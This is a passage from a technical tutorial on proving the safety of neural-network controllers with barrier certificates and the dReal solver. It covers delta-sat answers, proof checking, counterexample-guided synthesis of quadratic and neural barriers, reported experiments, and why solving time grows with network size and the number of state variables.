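- A boundary state has a Lie derivative of zero or more. The equation x² = 2.25 prunes [−3, 3] to [−1.5, 1.5]. A split at zero and another round of pruning leave tiny boxes around −1.5 and 1.5, and the Lie derivative in both is about −1.47.

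This completes the safety proof, which is short because a boundary in one dimension consists of two points, and pruning finds them directly. The car's boundary is an ellipse, which the solver has to cover with many small boxes.

### Checking the solver's own work

An "unsat" answer is exact only if the solver is correct. A "delta-sat" answer comes with a box that anyone can test, but "unsat" means that the solver found no such box, which a fault could also cause. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) report a fault they found while building dReal. When set to round upwards, the standard C library in the then-latest version of Ubuntu gave a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592, although the sine of a real number never exceeds 1.

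Their remedy is to have the solver record its search as a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The proof is a tree. Each leaf is a claim that some constraint fails everywhere in one box, and each branching point is a claim that two smaller boxes together cover a larger one. For the query on [0.5, 1.6], the tree has two leaves, for [0.5, 1.05] and [1.05, 1.6]. The checker confirms each leaf with its own interval arithmetic and, if a leaf is too coarse to confirm, sends it back to the solver for more detail. The proof's length grows only in proportion to the number of search steps.

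Gao and colleagues tested this on inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres. The checker could not confirm all of the solver's "unsat" answers, because some of the basic facts about nonlinear functions that the solver relies on are easy to compute numerically but hard to derive from simple rules. An "unsat" answer is stronger evidence when its proof has been checked, but an engineer can't always get a checked proof.

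### What to do after "delta-sat"

When dReal returns "delta-sat", it can also return the box where its search ended. In the example in its documentation, dReal searches for a solution of sin(x) + cos(y) = z with a tolerance of 0.001 and returns a box less than 0.001 wide in each direction. One of the solver's developers explains in *Some questions about dReal* that every point in such a box satisfies the relaxed formula. In this example, the two sides differ by at most about 0.0004 anywhere in the box. A point in the box may still not satisfy the original formula, so the engineer's next step is to evaluate that formula at the point, using interval arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

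If the query contains an equation, the solver can return a box that contains no real violation. For the boundary at ±1.998 and a tolerance of 0.01, it could return a box around x = 2, where the Lie derivative is positive, at +0.0054. This is not a counterexample because B is 0.008 there, so x = 2 is not on the boundary. To confirm a violation, the engineer needs a small connected region in which B changes sign and the Lie derivative is zero or positive throughout. B must then be exactly zero somewhere in that region, and the Lie derivative violates the condition at that point. This test refutes the candidate x² − 4, whose value passes through zero between x² = 3.999 and x² = 4.001 while its Lie derivative stays above 0.004.

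Tuncali and colleagues' main query has no equation for the boundary, so evaluating the Lie derivative at the returned point is enough to tell whether the violation is real.

If the violation is not real, the engineer can reduce δ and run the query again. For the boundary at ±1.998, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 forces the solver to return "unsat". Gao and colleagues note that people who prove theorems numerically already work this way, refining the tolerance until they get the one "unsat" they need. However, the loop never ends if the Lie derivative is exactly zero on the boundary, as it is at about ±1.9987, and for the reason given above there may be no way to know this in advance. Each reduction also makes the solver split its boxes further.

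When the solver becomes too slow at smaller tolerances, the engineer can add margin by moving the boundary to where the inward motion is stronger, or by using an epsilon-barrier. In the small example, moving the boundary from ±1.998 to ±1.99 increases the size of the Lie derivative there from 0.0026 to about 0.034. This shrinks the certified interval by 0.4% and allows a tolerance more than ten times as large.

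If the violation is real, or if no boundary with enough margin separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, the engineer has to change the candidate. The engineer can then use the counterexample as data for the next candidate, which has to satisfy the conditions at that state.

Gao and colleagues argue that even a false alarm is informative, because a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. Gao (2014) goes further in *Descriptive Control Theory*, where he regards the slightly harder, perturbed version of the problem as the one engineers want to solve for properties such as stability. The boundary at ±1.998 supports this view, since a very weak push would carry the state across it.

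δ perturbs the formula, not the physical system, so the solver's answer can depend on how the barrier is scaled. The functions x² − 2.25 and 0.001x² − 0.00225 have the same sign everywhere, so they describe the same invariant interval. At its endpoints, ±1.5, the state moves inwards at a speed of 0.49, which is a comfortable margin. With δ = 0.001, the solver has to return "unsat" for the first function. For the second, it may return "delta-sat", because the Lie derivative at the boundary is only −0.0015 and the tolerance widens the boundary to include every x with x² between 1.25 and 3.25. That false alarm would result only from the candidate's scale. Multiplying the candidate by 1,000 removes it, as does dividing δ by 1,000. A reported tolerance is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the barrier.

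### Searching for parameters and checking them together

If the candidate barrier function is not fixed and the engineer knows only its form, such as a quadratic with unknown coefficients, the solver must find coefficients for which the conditions hold in all states. This is an exists-forall query. Kong and colleagues solve such queries with two nested searches. The outer search applies branch and prune to boxes of coefficients. The inner search looks for a state that violates the conditions for some coefficients in the current box. The solver then substitutes that state into the conditions to get constraints on the coefficients alone, and uses these to prune the box.

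In an example from Kong and colleagues, the solver must find an x in [−5, 5] such that x² + y² ≤ 25 for every y in [−4, 4]. The inner search finds the counterexample y = 4. Substituting it gives x² ≤ 9, which narrows the interval for x to [−3, 3]. Every remaining x satisfies the condition for every y, so the search ends.

Because the inner search is only delta-complete, it can return a false counterexample, meaning a state that doesn't violate the condition. Such a state prunes nothing, and the outer search could then accept a box of bad coefficients. To prevent this, the inner search looks only for violations of size at least ε and uses its own tolerance δ', with δ' < ε < δ, where δ is the overall tolerance. Any counterexample it finds then violates the condition by at least ε − δ', so it is a real counterexample. If it finds none, the condition holds to within ε, and therefore to within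 δ. Kong and colleagues set ε to 0.99δ and δ' to 0.98δ in their experiments. They also used a fast local optimizer to move each counterexample to a nearby state with a larger violation, which prunes more. On one four-dimensional test problem, this reduced the solving time from 8.2 seconds to 0.19.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the method found a quadratic Lyapunov function for a damped pendulum in 44 seconds and another for an oscillator with time-varying stiffness in 27 seconds. Both systems have two state variables, and both functions have three unknown coefficients.

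In these queries the engineer hopes for "delta-sat", which is the inexact answer. "Unsat" proves that no coefficients of the chosen form work, while "delta-sat" supplies coefficients that satisfy the conditions only to within δ. The pendulum query allowed for this by requiring the function's rate of change to be below −0.5 rather than just below zero, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the rate is certain to be below −0.45. The oscillator query had no such margin, so its "delta-sat" answer doesn't by itself prove that the function works. An engineer can then hold the coefficients fixed and run an ordinary query for a violation, where an "unsat" answer is exact and proves that there is none.

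The method suits Lyapunov functions better than barriers with a boundary-only condition. A Lyapunov function has to decrease throughout a region, and its rate of change at each state is linear in the coefficients, so each counterexample rules out all the coefficients on one side of a plane. A state that violates the boundary-only condition rules out only the candidates whose boundary passes through that state, which are a small fraction of the candidates. The outer search also gains a dimension with every coefficient, so it can handle three coefficients but not the hundreds of weights in a neural barrier.

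## Finding a candidate barrier for a neural controller

An engineer who has just trained a controller has the network, the plant's equations and the sets of starting and unsafe states, but no barrier function. The search for a candidate doesn't have to be rigorous, so it can use simulations, sampled data and approximate arithmetic. If dReal then returns "unsat" for every condition, the proof is valid however the engineer found the candidate.

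### Fitting a quadratic to simulations

Tuncali and colleagues start from a finished controller and look for a quadratic barrier. Their line-following car drives at constant speed V along a straight path, with distance error d and angle error θ. Their equation for d contains the direction of the path, but it simplifies to V sin θ, so the closed loop is

d' = V sin θ and θ' = −h(d, θ),

where h(d, θ) is the steering command that the network computes. The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ within π/16 (about 11 degrees) of zero. It is unsafe if d leaves the range from −5 to 5 or if θ comes within a tiny amount of a right angle.

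The barrier has the form B = W − ℓ. The function W is positive and falls along trajectories, and the number ℓ determines which level of W becomes the boundary. With no linear or constant terms, a quadratic W is

W = p₁d² + p₂dθ + p₃θ²,

and its rate of change along the car's motion is

W' = (2p₁d + p₂θ) V sin θ − (p₂d + 2p₃θ) h(d, θ).

At any particular state, d, θ and h(d, θ) are just numbers. The requirements W > 0 and W' < 0 at that state are therefore linear inequalities in the coefficients, even though h is a neural network. A linear program, which is a standard and fast type of optimization problem, can satisfy thousands of them at once. The search goes as follows:

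1. Simulate the car from random states between the starting set and the unsafe set.
2. Write down the two inequalities for the simulated states.
3. Solve the linear program to get a candidate W.
4. Use dReal to search the whole region outside the starting set for a state where W fails to fall.
5. If dReal returns such a state, simulate the car from there, add the new inequalities and go back to step 3.
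6. If dReal returns "unsat", choose ℓ and check that the resulting set contains every starting state and no unsafe one.

To see how a counterexample improves the candidate, let V = 1 and h = 0.1d + 0.4θ, and suppose the first candidate is d² + 6θ². Its rate of change is zero whenever the car is parallel to the path (θ = 0), so dReal could return the state d = 3, θ = 0 as a counterexample. The steering command there is 0.3, and the formula for W' gives −0.9p₂. The new inequality, −0.9p₂ < 0, forces p₂ to be positive, which tilts the ellipse. The next candidate could be W = d² + 2dθ + 6θ², which works because it falls at a rate of at least 0.1 everywhere in the safe region outside the starting set.

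The choice of ℓ then depends on geometry. An ellipse contains a rectangle if it contains the four corners, and the largest value of W at a corner of the starting rectangle is about 1.62. As ℓ grows, the ellipse reaches the limit on the angle at about 12.3 and the limit on the distance at about 20.8, so any ℓ between 1.63 and 12.3 works. Tuncali and colleagues check their choice with two more dReal queries, and if either fails, they try other values by binary search. The neural network doesn't appear in these queries, so they stay small however wide the network is.

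The simulations ran in MATLAB, whose arithmetic may differ slightly from dReal's. The difference can produce a bad candidate but not a false proof. If the linear program has no solution, or the loop reaches its iteration limit, the procedure ends without showing whether the car is safe.

### How the time depended on the network's width

Tuncali and colleagues ran this procedure on controllers with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 tanh neurons. They repeated it 30 times at each of 12 widths, with different random simulations each time. These are the averages for six of the widths:

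| Neurons | Candidates tried | Seconds per main query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

The linear program took only one or two seconds at every width, because the number of unknown coefficients doesn't depend on the network. The simulations also worked well for finding candidates, since the first candidate passed in all or nearly all runs at 700 and 1,000 neurons.

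The largest controller took about a fifth as long as the one with 300 neurons. Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to dReal's heuristics for splitting and pruning boxes, which usually work well but occasionally do badly. A wider network makes each box take longer to evaluate, but the number of boxes depends on the function the network computes, and each width has its own trained controller. The 30 runs seem to vary only the simulations, so each row probably describes a single network. A few very slow runs could also raise an average considerably. Twelve networks are too few to show how time grows with width, but they do show that a thousand neurons can be manageable.

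Other features made the problem easier, besides its two state variables and single hidden layer. The gradient of a quadratic barrier is linear, so the query multiplies the network's output only by p₂d + 2p₃θ. The starting set and the unsafe set were also well separated. Finally, the main query excluded the starting set, which includes the neighbourhood of d = 0, θ = 0. With good steering, d and θ stop changing there, so W' approaches zero and no fixed margin could hold.

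Tuncali and colleagues caution that they had not tried the method on real designs and so had not encountered the scaling problems such designs would bring. They expect controllers with internal memory, such as recurrent networks, to make the query harder.

### Barriers that are neural networks

Some safe systems have no elliptical barrier. In one two-dimensional benchmark, (−1.2, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.5) are starting states, and the line segment between them passes through an unsafe region near (0.5, 0.35). An ellipse that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so every ellipse around the starting states also contains unsafe states. A barrier for this system needs a boundary that bends inwards.

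Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, proposed using a neural network as the barrier, and believed they were the first to do so. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so in principle the boundary can have any shape. The barrier has to be differentiable, which rules out ReLU neurons because ReLU has a corner at zero. Zhao and colleagues replaced max(v, 0) with v/2 + √(v²/4 + 0.0001), which they call Bent-ReLU. It rounds off the corner, with a value of 0.01 at v = 0, and stays close to ReLU elsewhere.

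They trained each barrier on a fixed set of sampled states and checked it after training. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, run the solver during training. Their method is counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop in which a learner proposes a candidate and a verifier returns states that violate the conditions. Tuncali and colleagues' procedure has the same structure, with a linear program as the learner. Counterexample-guided synthesis originated in software as a way to generate programs automatically, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that it works surprisingly well given how imprecise the learner is.

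The learner minimizes a loss function, which in its simplest form adds up three kinds of penalty over the sampled states:

- the value of B at any starting state where it is positive;
- the size of B at any unsafe state where it is negative;
- the Lie derivative of B at any state near the boundary where it is positive.

The third penalty has to cover a band of states where B is close to zero, because a random sample almost never lands exactly where B is zero.

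Peruffo and colleagues found two problems with this loss. The first two penalties fall to zero as soon as B has the right sign, so training tends to produce candidates that barely satisfy the conditions at the samples and fail just beside them. They therefore added a small, capped reward for values of B well on the correct side of zero. Training can also reduce the third penalty to zero by reshaping B until no sample lies in the belt, without making the Lie derivative negative anywhere. They replaced this penalty with a reward for samples in the belt where the Lie derivative is negative, so a B with no samples in its belt gets no reward from this term.

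The verifier checks the starting and unsafe states first because those queries are quick. It checks the boundary only if both return "unsat". The boundary query is the bottleneck, since it combines the equation B = 0 with the long formula for the Lie derivative. If it exceeds its 60-second time limit, the verifier searches a thin belt around the boundary instead. A state from that belt may not be a true counterexample, but it can still be useful training data.

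One counterexample adds little to a sample of 500 or 1,000 states, and finding more with the solver is slow. Peruffo and colleagues therefore scatter random points around the counterexample and move each in the direction that makes the violation worse. This takes very little time because software for training neural networks already computes the gradients needed.

However, the boundary query they print is the unsound version, because it searches only for Lie derivatives strictly greater than zero. Their training favours clearly negative values, so a false proof is unlikely. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) later use the correct query in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, searching for values of zero or more.

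### Choosing a solver

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, gives exact answers for polynomials, so its counterexamples are always real. But it can't handle sines, exponentials or tanh. Peruffo and colleagues mostly use barrier networks whose activation functions are powers, such as squares and cubes, because these networks multiply out to polynomials. Each such layer multiplies the degree, so two layers of squares give degree four and three give degree eight. They keep the degree low by alternating these layers with linear ones.

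dReal accepts all these functions but may return false counterexamples. Edwards and colleagues point out that the loop may therefore never end, even when the candidate is valid. If the controller contains tanh neurons, the closed loop is not polynomial whatever the barrier looks like, so Z3 is not an option for the steering networks. A ReLU controller on a polynomial plant leaves the choice open in principle, since each piece of its closed loop is polynomial.

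How a formula is written also affects how long the solver takes. Peruffo and colleagues ran SOSTOOLS, which finds polynomial barriers by convex optimization, on their eight benchmarks. It quickly produced candidates for five, but Z3 confirmed only one. Z3 refuted another and ran out of time on the remaining three, which had long decimal coefficients of very different sizes. Edwards and colleagues round the coefficients of each candidate before checking it. Rounding can't invalidate a proof, because the solver checks the rounded function.

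### What the neural-barrier experiments tested

Peruffo and colleagues verified the first four systems below with dReal and the others with Z3. The times are in seconds:

| System | States | Barrier | Learning | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | cubic, three layers of 10 neurons | 27.2 | 0.04 |
| Exponential | 2 | cubic, 10 neurons | 13.9 | 0.01 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | quadratic, 10 neurons | 19.6 | 0.01 |
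| Polynomial | 2 | tanh network | 64.3 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid | 2 | quadratic, 3 neurons | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| Linear, fourth order | 4 | linear, 2 neurons | 76.8 | 0.17 |
| Linear, sixth order | 6 | linear, 2 neurons | 74.9 | 1.30 |
| Linear, eighth order | 8 | linear, 2 neurons | 95.8 | 74.6 |

No ellipse can serve as a barrier for the "polynomial" system, so the flexibility of a network was useful there. The eight-state result is less impressive than it sounds, because the system is linear and the barrier network has linear activations. Such a network computes a linear function however many neurons it has, so the barrier is a flat plane through the state space. Even so, checking took 57 times as long with eight states as with six.

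It's also unclear how much the counterexamples contributed. On the obstacle problem, Peruffo and colleagues' first candidate passed, so the loop never used a counterexample, although they credit their speed to starting with a small sample and adding counterexamples to it. The earlier method of Zhao and colleagues needed about 3,200 seconds of training and 1,000 seconds of checking on the same problem. The difference must come from the small sample and the simple polynomial barrier, along with any effect of the different hardware and solver.

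Peruffo and colleagues report that earlier methods based on convex optimization failed on the Darboux system with polynomials of degree six, whereas their network succeeded with a cubic. A cubic is a degree-six polynomial whose coefficients above degree three are zero, so the earlier template was flexible enough. The obstacle must have been the search method or the stricter conditions it imposed.

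None of these systems has a neural controller. The aircraft in the obstacle problem has a controller, but it is a formula with a few trigonometric terms. The results therefore show how the method handles different barriers and numbers of states, but not controllers of different sizes.

The same research group developed the loop into a software tool called Fossil. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) compares the tool's second version with its first on a barrier network with two layers of ten sigmoid neurons. The success rate rose from 50% to 100% over ten runs, and the average time fell from 102 seconds to 29. A run fails if it finds no valid barrier within 25 rounds of the loop, so a failure does not show that the system is unsafe.

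*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) verifies the barrier during training, without a separate solver. Training computes guaranteed bounds on B and its Lie derivative over whole regions, and the loss penalizes the worst value the bounds allow. A loss of zero proves that B is a valid barrier. On the eight-state linear system, this method took 1.0 second on average and succeeded in all ten runs, while Fossil took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight. On the exponential system, Fossil took only 0.1 seconds, but the new method took 19 seconds.

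In their experiments, a linear barrier always worked for the four-state linear system but never for the two-state exponential one, which did best with two layers of nonlinear neurons. The right barrier size seems to depend more on how nonlinear the dynamics are than on the number of states. This matters for neural controllers because they make the closed loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear.

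### Training the controller and the barrier together

If the engineer hasn't settled on a controller yet, training can adjust it to make the proof easier. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trains a controller with 5 ReLU neurons together with a barrier with 10 Bent-ReLU neurons. The loss has the same three parts as before. The third part contains the Lie derivative, which depends on the controller's output, so reducing this part changes both networks.

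One of their examples is Tuncali and colleagues' car, with V = 1 and almost the same starting and unsafe sets. The training data is a 256 by 256 grid of states, and no simulation is necessary. Before checking the result with iSAT3, an SMT solver that also works with intervals, they replace Bent-ReLU and its derivative with straight-line pieces and guaranteed error bounds.

The first pair of networks for the car reached zero loss but failed the check. Zhao and colleagues then trained the pair further, requiring the Lie derivative to be below −0.01 near the boundary rather than just below zero, and the new pair passed. Harder problems needed a margin on the angle between the direction of motion and the boundary. When the state moves fast, the Lie derivative can be strongly negative even if the motion is almost parallel to the boundary, and a small error in the barrier's gradient can then reverse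 the sign. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the Lie derivative by the speed and by the length of the gradient, which leaves a number that depends only on the angle, and added a penalty on this number to the loss.

The two networks had the same sizes in all five examples, so the checking times in seconds reflect differences between the systems:

| System | States | Learning | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
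| Car | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Three-state test system | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

The check for the system with three state variables took more than an hour and a half, over eighty times as long as for the slowest two-state system. The extra dimension may not explain the whole increase, because the equations also differ. Network size certainly doesn't explain it, since the controller had only five neurons and the barrier ten.

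A controller that passes the check may still drive badly. The first verified controller kept the car within the limit of 5 but let it settle far from the path. A larger safety margin reduced the final error, though it stayed above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues then added loss terms that make the car settle only near zero error. After some tuning, the network performed about as well as a standard linear controller. This is reasonable for five neurons, but the example gives no reason to prefer a network over the linear controller.

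Fossil 2.0 can also train a controller along with the barrier. It proposes one specific controller and checks the resulting closed loop. Edwards and colleagues avoid control barrier functions, which require only that some safe input exists at each state, because they expect SMT solvers to scale poorly when checking that condition.

When the system also has to reach a target, the loss includes an extra term that rewards the controller for moving the state towards the origin. Over 60 runs, this term raised the success rate from 80% to 97% and cut the average time from 10.6 seconds to 7.1.

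Almost all the controllers in the main Fossil experiments are linear, and those in the tool's own benchmarks have fewer than 10 neurons in one hidden layer. The exception in the main experiments is a safety problem with three states, a tanh controller and a barrier of 15 tanh neurons. The proof covers both networks together, but both are tiny. Fossil solved the problem in nine runs out of ten, taking 12 seconds on average and 51 at most, and checking took about four-fifths of the average time.

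### Choosing between a template and a network

An engineer who has already trained a large controller to perform well needs a proof about that network. Tuncali and colleagues' approach is meant to provide one, whereas joint training would replace the network with another. Only the steering experiments show an SMT solver verifying a wide, previously trained controller, and they used a quadratic barrier.

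Replacing the quadratic with a neural barrier would make the query considerably longer. Suppose the barrier for the car has one hidden layer, and its neuron i computes σ(a_i d + b_i θ + c_i) and has output weight v_i. Its Lie derivative is

B' = V sin θ · Σ v_i a_i σ'(a_i d + b_i θ + c_i) − h(d, θ) · Σ v_i b_i σ'(a_i d + b_i θ + c_i),

where σ' is the derivative of the activation function. The factor multiplying the controller's output used to be p₂d + 2p₃θ, and is now a sum with one nonlinear term for every neuron in the barrier. A second hidden layer would multiply each of these terms by another sum of derivatives. Interval arithmetic bounds the factors of a product separately, so the bounds become looser and the solver has to split its boxes further.

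With a neural barrier, the engineer also can't use Tuncali and colleagues' simpler main query, which has no equation for the boundary. A neural barrier's Lie derivative is usually negative only near the boundary, so the query must include the equation B = 0, which contains the whole network.

Language models may offer a compromise by writing the barrier as a short formula, which keeps the query small without restricting the barrier to an ellipse. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that writes a formula instead of fitting the coefficients of a template. *BarrierBench* uses prompts to generate a barrier and a controller together, with instructions to use explicit numbers as coefficients and avoid unnecessary complexity. But the controllers these prompts produce are also short formulas, so they don't pose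 the difficulty that a trained network does.

For a finished controller, it makes sense to try a quadratic first. The linear program takes seconds, and if it has no solution, no quadratic of that form decreases at every simulated state. The engineer then knows, before running dReal, that this template won't work with the easier query. An elliptical barrier may still exist, because a barrier only has to decrease at its own boundary.

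## Why solving time grows with the network and the state space

dReal's solving time is roughly the number of boxes it examines multiplied by the time it spends on each. The time per box grows in proportion to the length of the formula, so a hidden layer with ten times as many neurons makes each box take about ten times as long. The number of boxes can grow much faster, usually because of loose bounds on the network, many state variables, thin safety margins or the derivative of a neural barrier. These causes have different remedies, so an engineer whose query is still running after several hours needs to know which of them is responsible.

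### Bounds that ignore shared inputs

In the query about x − 2 tanh(2x), interval arithmetic gave a loose bound because it let the two occurrences of x take different values. A neural network makes this worse, because every neuron in its first hidden layer depends on the same few state variables. Suppose a network subtracts one neuron's output from another's:

tanh(3x) − tanh(3x − 0.1), with x in [0, 1].

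The first term lies between 0 and 0.995, and the second between −0.100 and 0.994. Interval arithmetic combines these extremes and gives a range of about [−0.99, 1.09] for the difference between the terms. The true range is about [0.001, 0.1] because the two neurons rise together, so the bound is about 21 times too wide.

To prove that tanh(3x) − tanh(3x − 0.1) is positive, the solver has to split the interval into smaller boxes. On a box from l to u, the lower bound is tanh(3l) − tanh(3u − 0.1), which is positive only if the box is narrower than 1/30. Repeated halving reaches that width with 32 boxes. If the two neurons were more alike, with 0.01 in place of 0.1, the solver would need 512 boxes.

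These errors add up across the width of a layer. For a network that computes Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ), the interval bound on a small box can be as wide as the box multiplied by Σ|vᵢwᵢ|. The true output changes more slowly if positive and negative terms cancel. In the example, the sum is 6, but the true slope never exceeds 0.23. Fifty such pairs would bring the sum to 300, and it would still be 300 if half the pairs had the opposite sign, even though the network's output would then be zero everywhere. The amount of cancellation therefore matters more than the number of neurons, which may partly explain why the widest steering network was not the slowest to verify.

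The errors multiply from layer to layer. Each neuron in the second layer takes a weighted sum of intervals that are already too wide. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 8, an error in the first layer can become 8 times larger in the second and 64 times larger in the third. The function tanh limits this growth by keeping every output between −1 and 1, but an interval that has grown to [−1, 1] provides no new information about the neuron. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that plain interval propagation "naively pushes independent ranges forward". They instead pass linear bounds through the network, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons.

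To test for lost correlation, the engineer can take a box from a part of the region where the solver is slow, compute the interval bound on the Lie derivative over the box, and compare it with the derivative's values at a few thousand random points in the box. A bound many times wider than the sampled range is evidence of lost correlation.

### The number of state variables

Suppose the solver must divide each axis into 100 intervals. Two state variables would then give 10⁴ boxes, and six would give 10¹². At a million boxes per second, the search would take a hundredth of a second with two variables, about eleven and a half days with six, and more than 300 years with eight. A feedforward controller adds no state variables, however wide it is, so it doesn't change these box counts.

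In practice the solver needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it discards large boxes wherever the condition is easy to prove. A barrier condition that applies only on the boundary also reduces the number of boxes, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the region. With 100 cells per axis and six state variables, covering the boundary would take about 10¹⁰ boxes. Tuncali and colleagues' main query covers a whole region, so it doesn't benefit from this reduction.

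Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the number of boxes for a simple search of this type. Their algorithm evaluates a function at the centre of each box and uses an upper limit K on its slope to bound it elsewhere. For n state variables, each with a range of length 1, and a precision of δ, the worst case is on the order of

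(√n · K/δ)ⁿ

boxes. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 20,000 for two state variables and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for six. Halving δ multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by 64, so a demand for precision that costs little in two dimensions can be unaffordable in six.

An engineer can measure the effect of dimension by holding some state variables constant and running the query over the rest. If the solving time rises by a large and similar factor each time another variable is allowed to vary, the number of state variables is the main problem.

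### Thin margins

The solver can discard a box only if the error in its bound is smaller than the margin by which the condition holds there. For small boxes, the error is roughly proportional to the width of the box, so if the margin is half as large, the boxes have to be half as wide. This doubles the number of boxes along the boundary of a two-dimensional set, which is a curve, and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional set, whose boundary has five dimensions. The solver needs fewer boxes if the margin is thin only in a small part of the boundary.

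In the extreme case, the margin is zero, as it always is for a Lyapunov function at the equilibrium. Suppose the rate of change is

W' = −x² + xy − y²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. On a box where x and y both lie between −w and w, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of w². This is positive however small w is, so the solver can never discard the box. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which uses dReal to check learned controllers, therefore cuts a small ball around the equilibrium out of the query and proves stability inside it by a separate local argument. A boundary-only barrier condition avoids the problem as long as the equilibrium isn't on the boundary.

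Margins can also be thin at the edge of a certified set. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), small violations can remain near the inner and outer levels of a Lyapunov function even after training on counterexamples. Engineers typically use binary search to find the tightest levels they can verify. Each attempt requires another solver query, and the last queries are the slowest because they have the least margin.

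A local optimizer can locate thin margins before the solver starts. The engineer runs it from many points on the boundary to find where the Lie derivative is closest to zero. If the smallest margin is far below the typical one, and moving the boundary slightly inwards makes the query much faster, the thin margin is causing the long solving time.

### The derivative of a neural barrier

A neural barrier also makes the solver bound the gradient of a network. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write it as a product with one matrix for each layer. For two hidden layers, it is

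∇B = W₃ · diag(σ'(y₂)) · W₂ · diag(σ'(y₁)) · W₁,

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices, y₁ and y₂ are the inputs to the activation functions in each hidden layer, and diag places the derivatives σ' on the diagonal of a matrix. If both layers have 128 neurons, each component of the gradient is a sum of 128 × 128 = 16,384 products. The factors are not independent, because y₂ is itself a function of y₁. The velocity f(x), which multiplies the gradient, depends on the same state too.

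Such products loosen the bounds even with one neuron. Suppose the barrier contains the neuron tanh(x) and the state follows x' = −x. The neuron's contribution to the Lie derivative is then −x(1 − tanh²x). For x in [0, 2], −x lies between −2 and 0 and 1 − tanh²x lies between 0.07 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of [−2, 0]. The true range is about [−0.45, 0], because 1 − tanh²x is small when x is large. *Two-Stage Learning* reports that linear bounds also handle multiplication badly.

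A barrier made of ReLU neurons has a constant gradient on each of its linear pieces, so on each piece the solver only has to handle the system's dynamics. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* checked such barriers piece by piece. In its experiments, dReal still took longer than the optimization step in every case that needed both. Listing the pieces took even longer.

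The simplest test for this cause is to time a query that contains the barrier but not its derivative, such as the check that no unsafe state has B ≤ 0. If that query finishes quickly and the one with the Lie derivative doesn't, the number of states is probably not the only obstacle. Only the slower query includes the controller and the plant, so the engineer can temporarily replace the controller with a simple linear law to see how much of the difference is due to the barrier.

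### What complexity theory predicts

In their 2012 paper on delta-complete solvers, Gao and colleagues also showed that the bounded problem is NP-complete for formulas made from standard functions, such as addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines, if there is a limit on how deeply the functions nest. A proposed solution is then easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof of hardness uses real variables to represent true-or-false ones. A constraint forces each real variable to be 0 or 1, and any tolerance below 0.5 keeps the two values apart.

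The theorem requires all variables to stay within one fixed interval and all functions to come from one fixed, finite list. A nested expression such as tanh(tanh(x)) counts as a separate function, so a finite list limits the nesting. Without this limit, even evaluating a formula at a single point could take exponential time. For example, computing √x near zero to k binary digits requires about 2k digits of x, and each further square root doubles the requirement. Twenty nested roots would need about a million times as many digits as the answer has.

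This assumption is a problem for deep networks because each layer adds another level of nesting, and no finite list can include a whole family of ever deeper networks. The list can include any particular network as one of its functions, but that network is then fixed, so the theorem doesn't show how the difficulty grows with depth.

Networks of tanh neurons with moderate weights are much easier to evaluate than nested square roots. If each layer magnifies an error in its input by at most a factor of 8, ten layers magnify it by at most 8¹⁰, or about a billion, and 30 extra binary digits make up for that. But extra digits don't tighten loose interval bounds. The solver has to use narrower boxes instead, and in the worst case they would have to be about a billion times narrower.

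*Hyperlyve* (2026) proves a related result, that checking whether a Lyapunov function decreases is co-NP-complete when the function is a ReLU network. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete. The proof uses a network whose slope is constant throughout the region considered, so the hardness in this proof comes from the system's dynamics and the number of state variables. A simpler network wouldn't remove it.

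These theorems describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the number of variables, so they don't predict how long a particular query will take. With two state variables, a fixed tolerance and a fixed list of functions, the grid in the decidability proof has a fixed number of points, so the hardness result has little bearing on the steering problem. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, point out that solvers can handle many large instances of NP-hard problems. They also show that using a Lyapunov function puts the stability problem in a lower complexity class than working from the definition of stability, which is a theoretical reason to look for a certificate.

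### Published dReal timings

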